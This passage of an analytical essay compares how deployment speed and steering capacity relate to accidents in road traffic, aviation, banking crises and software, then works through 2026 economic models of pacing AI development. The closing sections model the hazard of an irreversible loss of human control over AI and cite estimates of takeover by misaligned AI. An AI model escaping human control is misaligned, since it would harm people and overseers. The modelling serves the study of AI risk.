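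Credit default swaps grew faster still. In these contracts, one firm charges a fee to cover another's loss if a borrower fails to pay. The industry's trade association counted $0.9 trillion of them at the end of 2001 and $62 trillion at the end of 2007, so the total roughly doubled each year on average. These figures give the face value of the debt covered and include many contracts that cancel each other out, so they greatly overstate the money at risk.

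Supervisors could see the boom in published statistics on house prices and household debt. Greenwood and colleagues estimate that the probability of an American crisis within three years rose from 31 per cent in 2002 to 51 per cent in 2006, after allowing for booms elsewhere. Nobody had their model at the time, but thresholds calculated only from earlier data give similar results. Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York before the crisis, later wrote that financial crises "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". But a 51 per cent chance would be a good reason to take precautions, even though it is not a reliable forecast.

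It was much harder to see where the losses would fall. About half of subprime loans came from mortgage companies that federal bank supervisors did not examine. In December 2000, Congress had exempted most privately negotiated derivatives from regulation, and no public authority kept a full record of who owed what to whom. The insurer AIG had sold protection on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage-related securities. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress had created to oversee savings banks, was responsible for supervising the whole AIG group.

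More inspectors would not necessarily have helped. In January 2007, Barth and colleagues noted that about two dozen supervisors worked every day at Citibank's offices. Less than two years later, the government had to rescue Citibank's parent company, Citigroup. If steering capacity had been measured before the crisis by the number of inspectors per bank, Citibank would have ranked among the highest anywhere.

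Officials did act on mortgages and derivatives, but mostly late.

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Congress lets the Federal Reserve ban abusive practices by all mortgage lenders |
| September 2005 | The New York Fed presses 14 large dealers to clear a backlog of unconfirmed credit-derivative trades |
| December 2005 | Federal bank regulators propose guidance on risky types of mortgage |
| September 2006 | They issue the final guidance, which covers only the lenders they supervise |
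| June 2007 | They issue guidance on subprime loans |
| July 2008 | The Federal Reserve adopts binding rules for all mortgage lenders |
| October 2009 | Most of those rules take effect |
| July 2010 | Congress passes the Dodd-Frank Act, which brings most derivatives under regulation |
| March 2013 | The first firms have to put standard credit default swaps through central clearing houses |

The markets that financed mortgage securities froze in August 2007. Binding mortgage rules took about 45 months from the proposed guidance of December 2005, and the time available before the freeze was 20 months, a ratio of about 2.3. Counting from 2002, when the United States entered the red zone, the rules took about seven years and the time available was about five, a ratio of 1.4. The rules came after most subprime lenders had closed or stopped lending.

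Regulation of mortgages and derivatives failed for different reasons. The Federal Reserve had held the power to regulate all mortgage lenders since 1994 but barely used it, and an index of legal powers would have given it the top score anyway. Regulators had no such power over derivatives because Congress had removed it just before the market grew fastest. Officials and dealers could act quickly when they agreed there was a problem. Dealers cleared most of the 2005 paperwork backlog within about a year, but that reform did not address the size of the positions being taken.

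This case alone cannot establish how much the speed of growth mattered. Slower growth would have left fewer bad loans outstanding in 2007, but it would not have made the Federal Reserve exercise a power it had barely used for a decade.

### Recent studies of supervision inside banks

Recent research has moved from comparing countries to comparing banks, which makes it easier to measure what supervisors do. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that American supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. To test whether supervision changes outcomes, they used differences in supervisors' strictness during the 2008 crisis that were not caused by the banks' own condition. Stricter supervisors made banks admit more of their losses, and were more likely to close failing banks and to close them sooner.

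This is direct evidence that stronger steering shortens the response time. It is weaker evidence about crises, because supervisors may foresee the failure of a bank with mounting losses even if they did not recognise the boom that caused those losses. A revised version of *Supervising Failing Banks* adds that strict supervision reduced the costs of failures to the federal deposit insurer but could also reduce lending. Strict supervision during a crisis may therefore worsen the shortage of credit.

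The same research complicates the cross-country comparisons, because a bank's reported losses depend partly on how hard its supervisor pushes it to report them. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache counted a crisis when bad assets exceeded 10 per cent, so strict supervision could push a country over that threshold when lax supervision would have left the same losses hidden. This would make good supervision look less effective than it is.

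Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis (2026), in *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk*, use confidential quarterly data on large euro-area banks from 2020 to 2024 to study commercial property loans, and treat supervision as a set of separate activities. On-site inspections examine a bank's risks and controls in depth, but supervisors can inspect only selected banks. Targeted off-site reviews are less intrusive and cover many more banks. An agency that relies more on these reviews can therefore check more banks each year while learning less about each one, and its steering capacity would appear to rise if measured only by the number of checks.

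### Lending booms can weaken supervision

A lending boom may itself weaken supervision, so speed and steering capacity, treated separately so far, may be linked. While prices rise, borrowers in trouble can sell or refinance, so few loans go bad and supervisors have little evidence of a problem. Liberalisation can change both speed and steering capacity at once, because removing a limit on interest rates lets banks lend more freely and also removes a control. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache add that supervisors, like bankers, may acquire the skills they need only by working in the new system.

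Politics may also weaken supervision. Barth and colleagues describe how bankers can offer supervisors jobs, or win over politicians who then put pressure on supervisors. A boom gives bankers more money to do this. Barth and colleagues also warned that growing demand was making specialists in financial risk more expensive, and that most supervisory agencies would never be able to afford enough of them.

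If supervision weakens during credit booms, the ratio of speed to steering can rise much faster than credit growth. Suppose credit grows by 5 per cent a year and supervisors inspect every bank annually. If growth rises to 15 per cent and supervisors reach each bank only every three years, growth triples and inspections become a third as frequent, so the ratio rises ninefold. Supervision would have to be measured every year, because a measurement taken before the boom would miss most of that increase, although measuring steering before accidents is otherwise good practice.

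It also becomes harder to tell the effects of speed and steering apart. Let *G* be credit growth and *S* the strength of supervision, and suppose that

risk = *a* + *b* × *G* − *c* × *G* × *S*

so that supervision makes growth less dangerous. If growth also erodes supervision, with *S* = *s* − *k* × *G*, then

risk = *a* + (*b* − *c* × *s*) × *G* + *c* × *k* × *G*²

Risk would rise ever more steeply as credit growth increased, partly because failing supervision would add the squared term. Someone with data only on credit would miss this cause and might conclude that very fast growth is dangerous in itself. Failing supervision could partly explain the high crisis rates in Greenwood and colleagues' red zone, though soaring asset prices explain them at least as well.

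Steering capacity can also affect speed. Schularick and Taylor ask how far government insurance and rescues after 1945 encouraged banks to expand their borrowing and lending. If this support did encourage them, countries with the most capable authorities would tend to have the largest booms, and a simple comparison would make capable authorities appear to raise the risk of a crisis.

Researchers therefore need differences in supervision that the boom did not cause. Correia and colleagues used such differences, but during a crisis rather than the boom before it. The law and order scores are also less exposed to this problem, because a few years of fast lending are unlikely to change a country's courts much.

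There is some evidence that supervision can remain effective when conditions encourage risky lending. *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risktaking*, which uses loan records from 15 credit registers, reports that supervision above the national level reduced lending to the riskiest firms in Europe. This supervision also offset the extra risk that banks took on when monetary policy was loose, without cutting credit to more productive firms. The quality of national institutions helped to explain the results, as it did in the liberalisation study. The study measures risky lending rather than crises, and no euro-area country is among Laeven and Valencia's 13 new entries, so there is little evidence on whether this supervision also prevents crises.

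## What the three records show together

No published study appears to test one measure of speed against steering across road traffic, aviation and financial crises. The comparison below is therefore original, and it relies on studies designed to answer other questions. The closest published work is by Romney Duffey, a nuclear engineer who fitted a single equation to all three fields, but the equation includes neither speed nor steering.

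### One learning curve for cars, aircraft and banks

Duffey (2013), in *The Quantification of Systemic Risk and Stability*, assumes that people learn from their mistakes as they gain experience, but never stop making them altogether. The accident rate therefore falls quickly at first and then levels off:

λ(ε) = λ_m + (λ_0 − λ_m) × e^(−*k*ε)

Here ε is accumulated experience (flights flown, for example), λ_0 is the accident rate at the start, λ_m is the lowest rate people can reach, and *k* is how fast they learn. To compare fields, Duffey rescales each record so that experience runs from 0 to 1 and the avoidable part of the rate, the part above λ_m, starts at 1. On that scale a *k* of about 3 fits most records, which means the avoidable part falls by about 95 per cent by the end of a record.

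Duffey (2009) lists 181,086 deaths in American cars, 3,386 near-misses between airliners, the fatal crashes in some 210 million flights, and records from mining, surgery and rocket launches. Medical errors and shipping did not fit the pattern. Ships sank at a nearly constant rate of one per thousand ship-years in both 1800–1950 and 1972–1997, despite huge changes in technology.

The value of 3 is less universal than it looks, because it depends on when each record stops. If a field follows the curve with *k* = 3 and then doubles its total experience, the same curve has *k* = 6 on the new scale. Duffey's chart of American road deaths starts in 1966. If it ran from 1923 to 2025, a curve with *k* = 3 and the 2025 rate as the minimum would give about 16 deaths per 100 million miles in 1961, when the actual rate was 4.9. A *k* large enough to match 1961 gives about 2 for 1972, less than half the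 actual rate.

The equation fits aviation better. A curve that falls exponentially with accumulated flights stays within a factor of about 1.5 of Barnett's figures for the risk of death per boarding, but a steady yearly fall fits more closely, within a factor of 1.3. Duffey also concluded from crashes between 1970 and 2000 that airlines had reached the lowest attainable rate. Passengers' risk of death has since fallen to about a tenth of its 1990s level.

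The financial part is the weakest. In one version, Duffey treats the world economy's growth rate as the "failure" that people learn to reduce, which would make stagnation a success. In another, Duffey counts eight global crises from 1870 to 2008 and fits the curve to the number of crises so far divided by the years elapsed. The fit is close (r² = 0.96), but the first crisis came in 1873, only three years into the count, which makes the starting rate very high. If the count began in 1874, the rate would barely fall, from 0.059 a year at the next crisis to 0.052 at the last.

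Duffey also applies aviation's supposed minimum rate, one failure per 100,000 to 200,000 hours, to a world market that operates around the clock. That gives a crisis every 11 to 23 years, and the actual average was one every 17 years. The match depends on treating the whole world as one market. At the same rate, a hundred national markets would have four to nine crises a year in total, while Laeven and Valencia's worldwide list averages about three.

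Duffey's equation applies Minter's view of road deaths, that people learn from accumulated use, to all three fields. If that is right, faster deployment brings the same accidents sooner but does not add to them. Haubrich, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, pointed out in a comment on the paper that such learning is awkward because people have to suffer some failures in order to prevent others.

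AK's ratio includes speed and steering, but AK scores past cases inconsistently. The Acceleration Paradox counts all of commercial aviation as a single success in its *Case studies*, while AK's book describes the 737 MAX as a disaster caused by bypassing aviation's safeguards.

### The three records side by side

The table sets out the most relevant comparisons from each field.

| Comparison | Measure of speed | Measure of steering | Outcome | Interaction tested? | Result |
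|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads: 16 countries, 1970–1999 | Growth in traffic | None | Fall in deaths per kilometre | No | Death rates fell slightly more where traffic grew faster |
| Aviation: world, since 1959 | Growth in flights | None | Fatal accidents per flight | No | The rate fell fastest in the early years of rapid growth |
| Aviation: 8 regions, 2019–2025 | None | Share of accident investigations completed | Accidents per flight | No | No clear relationship |
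| Finance: 14 countries, 1870–2008 | Growth in bank loans | Before or after the Second World War | Start of a crisis | Indirectly | Loan growth looked less dangerous after the war, but this could be chance |
| Finance: 53 countries, 1980–1995 | Whether banks had been liberalised | Law and order score | Start of a crisis | Yes | Liberalisation was less dangerous where the score was higher |
| Finance: 107 countries, 1999 survey | None | Supervisors' legal powers | Systemic crises | Not with speed | No relationship |

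Most of the comparisons omit either speed or steering. Only the study of 53 countries tests an interaction with a direct measure of institutions, and it does not measure the pace of liberalisation. The next table applies the four conditions for a real test.

| Comparison | Steering measured independently? | Measured beforehand? | Does steering improve on speed alone? | Does it predict new cases? |
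|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads: 16 countries | No measure | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Aviation: world | No measure | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Aviation: 8 regions | Yes | No, the periods overlap | Not tested | Not tested |
| Finance: 14 countries | Only by period | Yes | Unclear | Yes, but using loan growth alone |
| Finance: 53 countries | Yes | Probably, since courts change slowly | Yes for liberalisation, not tested for its pace | Not tested |
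| Finance: 107 countries | Yes | Mostly not | Not tested | Not tested |

No comparison meets all four conditions. The study of 53 countries comes closest, but its estimate rests on about 21 crises and is only just distinguishable from zero. There is therefore only modest evidence that good institutions make a risky change safer, and almost no evidence that they matter more when the change is fast.

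Rapid deployment alone predicts trouble in finance but not on the roads or in the air. One reason may be that banks have to accept weaker borrowers to lend much more, whereas an extra flight is usually about as safe as the one before it. Bank failures also spread, while one car crash rarely causes another in a different city.

Part of the difference may also come from counting crises per country per year rather than per loan. If a country doubles its lending and the danger per loan stays the same, it may well have more crises per year. The results of financial studies could reflect this effect of exposure, which the other two records remove.

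Comparing the three fields cannot show whether the effect of speed depends on steering. Aviation could be classed as fast and well steered, roads as slower and poorly steered, and finance as fast and poorly steered, which gives three data points. But the simplest model with an interaction has four unknowns: a baseline, an effect of speed, an effect of steering and the interaction itself. Three data points cannot determine all four, so any explanation of the differences between the fields will fit. The test has to come from variation within each field.

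### Circular measures and reversed causes

Even with better data, a test could easily go wrong. The simplest mistake is to infer good steering from the absence of accidents. If we call aviation well steered because few planes crash, we can't then use it as evidence that good steering prevents crashes.

Accidents also lead to regulation, which can make regulation appear to increase a risk that it reduces. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, half have few inspectors and half have many. In one year, 10 of the 50 poorly inspected firms (20 per cent) and 5 of the 50 well-inspected firms (10 per cent) have an accident. The 10 poorly inspected firms that had accidents then hire more inspectors. Although inspection halved the risk, a researcher who arrives the next year finds that 15 of the 60 well-inspected firms (25 per cent) have had an accident and none of the 40 poorly inspected firms have.

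This is a realistic worry in all three fields. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, cites the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". AK goes further, writing that every safeguard in the book's history of technology came after the harm that proved it necessary. That is not quite true even of AK's own examples, since biologists agreed rules for recombinant DNA in 1975, before anyone had been hurt. The same worry applies to the survey of supervisors' powers, which came after most of the crises.

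The three records contain fewer independent cases than they appear to. Gaudry and Fridstrøm's 18 national peaks in road deaths fell within five years of each other, which suggests a shared cause. Airlines everywhere fly the same aircraft models, and many countries' credit booms ended together in 2008. Detecting an interaction between speed and steering also takes more cases than detecting an overall effect of speed. If half the cases are fast and half slow, and half of each group have strong steering, it takes four times as many cases to detect an interaction of the same size.

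Famous failures make a poor sample too. *AI Accidents*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, points out that even extreme accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger look predictable in retrospect. Choosing technologies for sudden change also skews a sample. A reader of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a forum post that compares historical technologies, objected that the post drew heavily on a list of discontinuous breakthroughs and so neglected important technologies that developed gradually.

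The three records leave out technologies that spread quickly and did little harm. Mobile phone subscriptions worldwide grew from about 11 million in 1990 to more than 5 billion in 2010. Many people feared that the phones would cause brain cancer, and regulators could not have known the long-term effects when most of those users signed up. Cancer registries have not shown the rise that people feared. Good steering does not explain this, because the phones seem not to have posed that danger. A test across technologies would therefore need to measure each one's danger separately from speed and steering, but nobody knows that danger in advance.

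The three records are also hard to compare because their units are not equivalent. They measure harm in road deaths, lost airliners and banking crises, and usage in kilometres, flights and loans. The harms differ in kind as well. *A Re-assessment of Road Accident Data-Analysis Policy* (Naveh and Marcus, 2002) contrasts traffic accidents, which are frequent, limited in their consequences and part of a voluntary activity, with nuclear meltdowns, which are rare, severe and involuntary. Banking crises are closer to meltdowns in this respect.

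Percentage growth puts speeds on a common scale, but it makes anything small look fast. Response time divided by time available has no units, so it is easier to compare across fields. This ratio ranges from 1.5 to more than 3,000 for Knight Capital, from 0.07 to 3.7 for the 737 MAX, and from 1.4 to 2.3 for American mortgages before 2008. The range within each case is too wide to rank the three, and all of them were chosen because they went badly.

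### Complexity, coupling and drift

Sociologists who study disasters usually explain them without reference to how fast a technology spread. The best-known theory comes from Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts interact in ways operators can neither foresee nor easily see, and tight coupling means that a fault in one part quickly affects others and leaves little time to intervene. As Kroll and colleagues explain, such a system can fail even when every part works as designed.

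Perrow doubted that better management could solve this. Tightly coupled systems need central control, so that everyone responds quickly and in a prescribed way, but complex ones need people on site who are free to work out what is happening. An organisation cannot easily do both. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact.

Perrow's two features correspond closely to the two times in the ratio. Complexity lengthens the response time, because people need longer to understand a fault, and tight coupling shortens the time available. At Knight, staff could not tell where the orders were coming from, and the losses grew every second. But both features depend on a system's design, not on how fast its use is growing. If Perrow is right, slowing deployment would reduce the number of accidents in a given year without making the system any safer to use.

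The three records fit this theory unevenly. Cars and roads are loosely coupled, and they produce many small accidents rather than a few large ones, as Perrow would expect. Aviation is harder for the theory to explain, because airliners have become far more complex since 1984, with computers between the pilot's controls and the wings, yet flying has become much safer. Finance before 2008 seems to fit well, since mortgage securities were hard to understand and losses spread quickly, but Perrow argued in 2010 that the meltdown was not a normal accident because powerful people had knowingly taken the risks. Complexity and speed are also hard to separate in finance, because the same instruments made the system more complicated and let credit grow faster.

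A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, took the opposite approach in the 1980s. They studied *high-reliability organisations*, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous and complex operations with very few accidents. They found constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of mistakes, and a habit of letting whoever knew most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. That habit was their answer to Perrow's dilemma, because it lets an organisation be centralised in normal times and decentralised in a crisis. *Tripwires* (Spear, 2018) makes a similar case for spreading problem-solving throughout an organisation. Counting specialist safety staff would not measure this kind of steering capacity.

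The Berkeley group chose organisations known for their good records, which biases the sample in the opposite direction from choosing famous failures. A good record can also be partly luck. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the handling of American nuclear weapons, which had never produced an accidental nuclear explosion. He found many more close calls than the record suggested, and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow's view.

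The two theories are easier to reconcile when one considers time. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues, who compare an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes move. Given enough time, the holes will line up and an accident will happen, as Perrow held. But that is of little practical use to someone running a plant for the next ten years, and good practices can keep the holes small or delay their alignment.

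Safeguards can also weaken when nothing goes wrong. Scott Snook called this *practical drift* in a study of how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Units had gradually replaced the official procedures with local habits that worked well enough day to day but failed when the units had to coordinate. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found a related pattern among American airlines, which improved after accidents and obviously dangerous near-misses, but not after near-misses that gave no clear warning of danger.

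Pressure to produce speeds up drift. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing, under commercial pressure, argued to regulators that the software behind the 737 MAX crashes had already worked well on a military tanker, though the MAX version differed in important ways. They also think the financial products of the 2000s gave firms a reason and a means to understate risk. *Machine Failing (2024)*, on military accidents, adds flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software to the usual causes.

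Drift supports part of the claim about speed, because a rush to expand can weaken steering, as it seems to in lending booms. But the pressure to expand can exist without rapid growth in use. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th mission, and NASA had flown only nine missions in its busiest year, so deployment was slow when measured by flights. The pressure came from NASA's promise of a much busier schedule, which its staff could not safely meet. Researchers might therefore learn more from overtime, missed inspections and postponed maintenance than from growth rates.

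These explanations make different predictions about steering in the years before an accident. If drift is the cause, independent measures of steering should worsen over those years. Under Perrow's theory, accidents can happen even where those measures stay high. The claim about speed and steering predicts that a given weakness will do more damage where use is growing fast. None of the three records has the yearly measures of steering that researchers would need to tell these explanations apart.

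### Frequent software releases

Software seems to be a direct counterexample to the idea that speed is dangerous. DORA, a research programme now run by Google, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. *Safe at any speed*, an essay on releasing software, draws on DORA surveys of more than 39,000 people, which link frequent releases with fewer failures.

| Group | How often teams release changes | Share of releases that fail | Time to recover from a failed release |
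|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Several times a day | 5% | Under an hour |
| High | Daily to weekly | 20% | Under a day |
| Medium | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Under a day |
| Low | Monthly to half-yearly | 40% | A week to a month |

The fastest teams did best and the slowest did worst, but teams in the second-fastest group had twice the failure rate of those in the third-fastest.

A team with a lower failure rate per release can still have more failures. A team that makes 1,000 releases a year and fails 5 per cent of the time has 50 failures, while one that makes four releases a year and fails 40 per cent of the time has one or two. The first team recovers within an hour each time, so it spends less than 50 hours a year dealing with failures, while the second spends roughly 270 to 1,170 hours. The advantage of frequent releases is therefore shorter, and probably smaller, failures, since each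 release changes little and the team can easily find and undo the fault.

The surveys cannot show that releasing more often causes this, because they rely on what people report about their own teams, and a team with good automated tests can both release often and fail rarely. *Safe at any speed* describes how Shopify, an online shopping platform, improved its testing. After the changes, 95 per cent of test runs finished within 18 minutes, down from 45, and the reliability of the tests rose from 88 to 97 per cent. *Safe at any speed* argues that slow tests frustrate developers, who then save up their changes and release them in large, risky batches. In this account, better tests improve a team's ability to steer, which lets it release more often.

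DORA also measures a different kind of speed: how often a team changes its product, not how fast use of it grows. A website with a constant number of users can change ten times a day, and a carmaker can double its sales of a model it never changes. Release frequency is partly a measure of steering, because a team that can release a new version within an hour can release a correction just as quickly.

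According to AK, a small, faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers within minutes in July 2024 because the company had not released it in stages. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which would be very fast for a regulator. But many of the computers could no longer start properly, and people had to repair them by hand, sometimes over several days. If the company had first tried the update on 1 per cent of those machines, about 85,000 would have crashed.

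### Can speed build steering capacity?

The software evidence suggests that going faster can sometimes improve steering, because people get more practice at finding and fixing faults. *Technology Speed Limits (2026)*, a theoretical paper, separates learning by doing from learning by waiting. Speed helps only with learning by doing, which requires people to use the technology and so to take risks with it. When people learn by waiting, they go without the technology's benefits in the meantime.

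Some people go further and argue that slow progress is the real danger. *Why slow progress is more dangerous than fast progress*, a short forum post, asks how many lives the seat belt would have saved if somebody had invented it ten years earlier. The example supports faster progress in safety, which raises steering capacity, but not faster car sales. One reader replied that the order matters, and that it might have been better to have seat belts and traffic lights before cars became common.

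How much people can learn by doing depends on how soon a particular fault comes to light and how easily somebody can fix it in products already in use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, estimates that a full cycle of development, deployment and learning from use takes about 10 years for cars and 45 for aeroplanes, yet aviation is much safer. The longer cycle covers a whole generation of aircraft, and airlines correct faults before it ends. They replaced the A330's airspeed probes within about seven months of the Air France crash.

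A delay in seeing faults does more harm when growth is fast. Suppose a bank introduces a new kind of loan whose faults take three years to appear. If lending stays constant, the bank will by then have lent three times the first year's amount on top of the original loans. If lending grows by 26 per cent a year, as American subprime lending did from 2001 to 2006, it will have lent almost five times that amount, and if lending doubles every year, 14 times. Software teams can learn from rapid releases because they often see a fault within minutes and can restore the old version, but a bank cannot take back a mortgage after the borrower has bought the house.

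## Models of how fast a risky technology should advance

The three historical records cannot show whether speed is dangerous in itself, because hardly anyone measured steering capacity alongside it. A mathematical modeller instead makes assumptions about how danger arises, then works out whether going slower would reduce it. The answer follows from those assumptions, so a model is not evidence about the world. But researchers can use it to find which assumption the case for slowing down depends on, and therefore what they would need to measure.

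In 2026, several economists published models of how fast a risky technology should advance, with AI as their main example. Speed means the growth of the technology's use in some of these models and the growth of its capability in others.

### A hazard rate with two kinds of danger

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI so that safety research could catch up. Two months later the economist Li Gan examined what a slowdown might achieve, in four papers that share one equation. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes it as

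λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here λ is the hazard rate, the current chance per month of a catastrophe, given that it has not happened yet. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. F is an index of capability that runs from 0 (an AI that fully automates software engineering) to 1 (an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks). The speed of development, dF/dt, is the capability gained per month.

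S is safety knowledge, which people build up through research. It is scaled so that adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard at every later level of capability.

The two terms in the bracket represent two kinds of danger. The first, h(F), is the *state hazard*, the danger of operating a system of capability F for a month. The second uses k(F), the danger of each unit of capability gained, which arises because nobody yet knows the properties of a stronger system. Multiplying k(F) by speed gives the *step hazard* per month. Gan compares the two hazards to the dangers climbers face on a mountain, where each day spent high up carries some risk and so does each stretch they climb.

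### Why speed cancels out

At half the speed, the step hazard is half as large each month but lasts twice as many months. Leaving safety knowledge aside, the hazard added up over the whole of development is

H = ∫ h(F) × (dt/dF) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The first term grows when development slows, because dt/dF is the time spent at each level of capability. The second term does not contain speed.

As a made-up example, suppose a technology advances steadily from F = 0 to F = 1, with h = 0.01 a month and k = 0.5.

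| Cumulative hazard | Development takes 10 months | Development takes 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| From steps, without safety learning | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| From operation, without safety learning | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total without safety learning | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Total if S grows by 0.086 a month | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A cumulative hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). Without learning, taking twice as long raises this probability from 45 to 50 per cent. With learning, taking twice as long lowers it from 33 to 28 per cent, because developers take most of the steps when they know more about safety.

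Under this equation, slowing down reduces risk only if safety knowledge grows with calendar time and that growth lowers risk by more than the longer exposure raises it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds the same in a full simulation. When safety research achieves nothing, neither competing developers nor a rule that binds them all would slow development to reduce risk.

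This is another form of the dispute over whether road safety improves with time, as Koornstra held, or with accumulated driving, as Minter held. If safety knowledge depended only on the capability reached, S would be the same at each step whether the path was fast or slow. Delay would then add months of operation without adding protection. Gan's simulations assume, as Koornstra did, that learning comes with time. Half of the usual learning in them needs no computing power of its own (developers might learn by studying systems already in use, for example), but it still accumulates at a steady rate per month.

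Speed could also matter more directly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* attributes step hazard to "destabilizing transitions during rapid capability jumps", but under the equation a rapid jump adds no more step hazard than a gradual one of the same size. If the monthly danger were instead proportional to the square of speed, the danger of each step would be proportional to speed, so halving the speed would halve the danger of each step even if nobody learned anything in the meantime.

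A squared term would make sense if haste leads people to skip checks, as the sociologists' accounts of drift suggest. Researchers could test for one by comparing upgrades of similar size that firms carried out at different speeds. If the rushed upgrades failed more often, the equation would need the squared term.

### A year's delay, worked through

Gan's scenario starts from a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe if development runs at full speed for 18 months. The corresponding cumulative hazard is −ln(0.25) = 1.386. (It can exceed 1 because it is a sum of rates and not a probability.)

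Suppose developers stop advancing capability for a year at the start, while safety research adds 0.086 to S every month. After 12 months S is higher by 1.03, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. If the year of waiting adds no hazard, the cumulative hazard falls to 1.386 × 0.356 = 0.493, and the probability to 1 − e^(−0.493), or about 39 per cent. In the scenario, operating the first system for the extra year adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, which brings the probability to 40 per cent.

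These inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the main ones from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. The group judged that the probability would fall from 75 to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group calls a risk limit enforced by such assessors its best guess at the ideal regulation.

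Gan treated that regime as if it were a year's pause and solved for the rate of safety learning that would produce 40 per cent, which was 0.086 a month. The calculation cannot support the view that a year's delay would nearly halve the risk, because it assumed the 40 per cent. The next table shows that different rates of learning give very different results. It keeps the full-speed probability at 75 per cent and includes the danger of waiting.

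| Growth of S per month | Later hazard multiplied by | Probability after a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 76% |
| 0.043 | 0.60 | 57% |
| 0.086 | 0.36 | 40% |
| 0.172 | 0.13 | 17% |

Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. The starting probability is also in dispute. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If the starting probability were 10 per cent, the same delay would lower it to about 4 per cent. The proportional reduction is nearly the same, but the risk falls by 6 percentage points instead of 35.

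A delay also reduces risk more when it comes earlier. A month's pause lowers the hazard by roughly the monthly growth of S multiplied by the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of operating the current system for that month. At the start, this reduction is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. It shrinks as systems become more dangerous to operate and less hazard remains ahead. From month 15.9 of the 18 it is negative, so a pause at the usual level of safety research would raise the risk.

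If we assume that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of development, and that half of what people learn early no longer applies to the final systems, the best time to start a one-year pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2.

Researchers could check part of this by applying the safety methods available in successive years to one AI system and counting its failures on the same tests. If failures fell by 8 per cent a month, that would match Gan's figure. Such tests would miss harms that nobody has thought to test for, which was Croy's objection to Collingridge. But they might show whether safety methods improve with time alone or only when developers have more capable systems to study.

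### More safety research without a slowdown

A developer can have more safety knowledge at each step without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a developer that uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. It can take extra computing power for safety from customers, in which case every new system still arrives on its original date, or from capability research, which also slows development.

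In the main example, customers give up services worth about two months of their normal supply, and the developer spends relatively more on safety early on. This better steering lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without any delay. The best rule that Gan tested, which could also slow capability research, did less than one percentage point better for the same loss of services. Each further cut in customers' computing power harms them more than the last, so slowing down is more attractive when society is willing to give up more for safety.

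This result relies on the assumption that quadrupling safety research's share of computing power makes learning 1.5 times as fast. Records of what safety teams achieved with larger and smaller budgets could test that figure.

The first of Gan's papers also contains a calculation that amounts to a ratio of response time to time available. In it, a regulator promises to keep the hazard below about 0.05 a month and to delay no system by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so S has to reach ln(57), or about 4.05. If all computing power went into safety research, S would grow by 0.236 a month and reach that level in 17.2 months. The time available is 30 months (18 at full speed plus the permitted 12), so the ratio is 17.2/30, or about 0.57.

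If safety research were half as productive, the ratio would be about 1.15 and no policy could keep both promises. A ratio slightly below 1 does not guarantee that a policy can keep them, because the developer also needs computing power to build the systems. Gan gives a policy that works for ratios up to about 0.83. The developer first spends a year on safety research and then follows the original development schedule, which by then takes a much smaller share of its computing power because the supply has grown. Whether any policy works for ratios between 0.83 and 1 remains open.

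### When developers compete

A single developer with these beliefs would proceed far more slowly than three competing ones. In the paper on racing, Gan finds that three rivals finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would extend development to 69 months and lower the probability to 6 per cent. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the probability would be 47 per cent.

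Each rival goes faster because it counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, since the other two bear the rest, and because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the market. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the month removes at least 0.083 of cumulative hazard, compared with 0.0025 under the common rule. But Gan chose the strength of competition so that the three firms would finish in 18 months, so the model explains the race without providing evidence that firms respond to competition this strongly. Researchers could test that by checking whether developers bring releases forward when a rival announces one.

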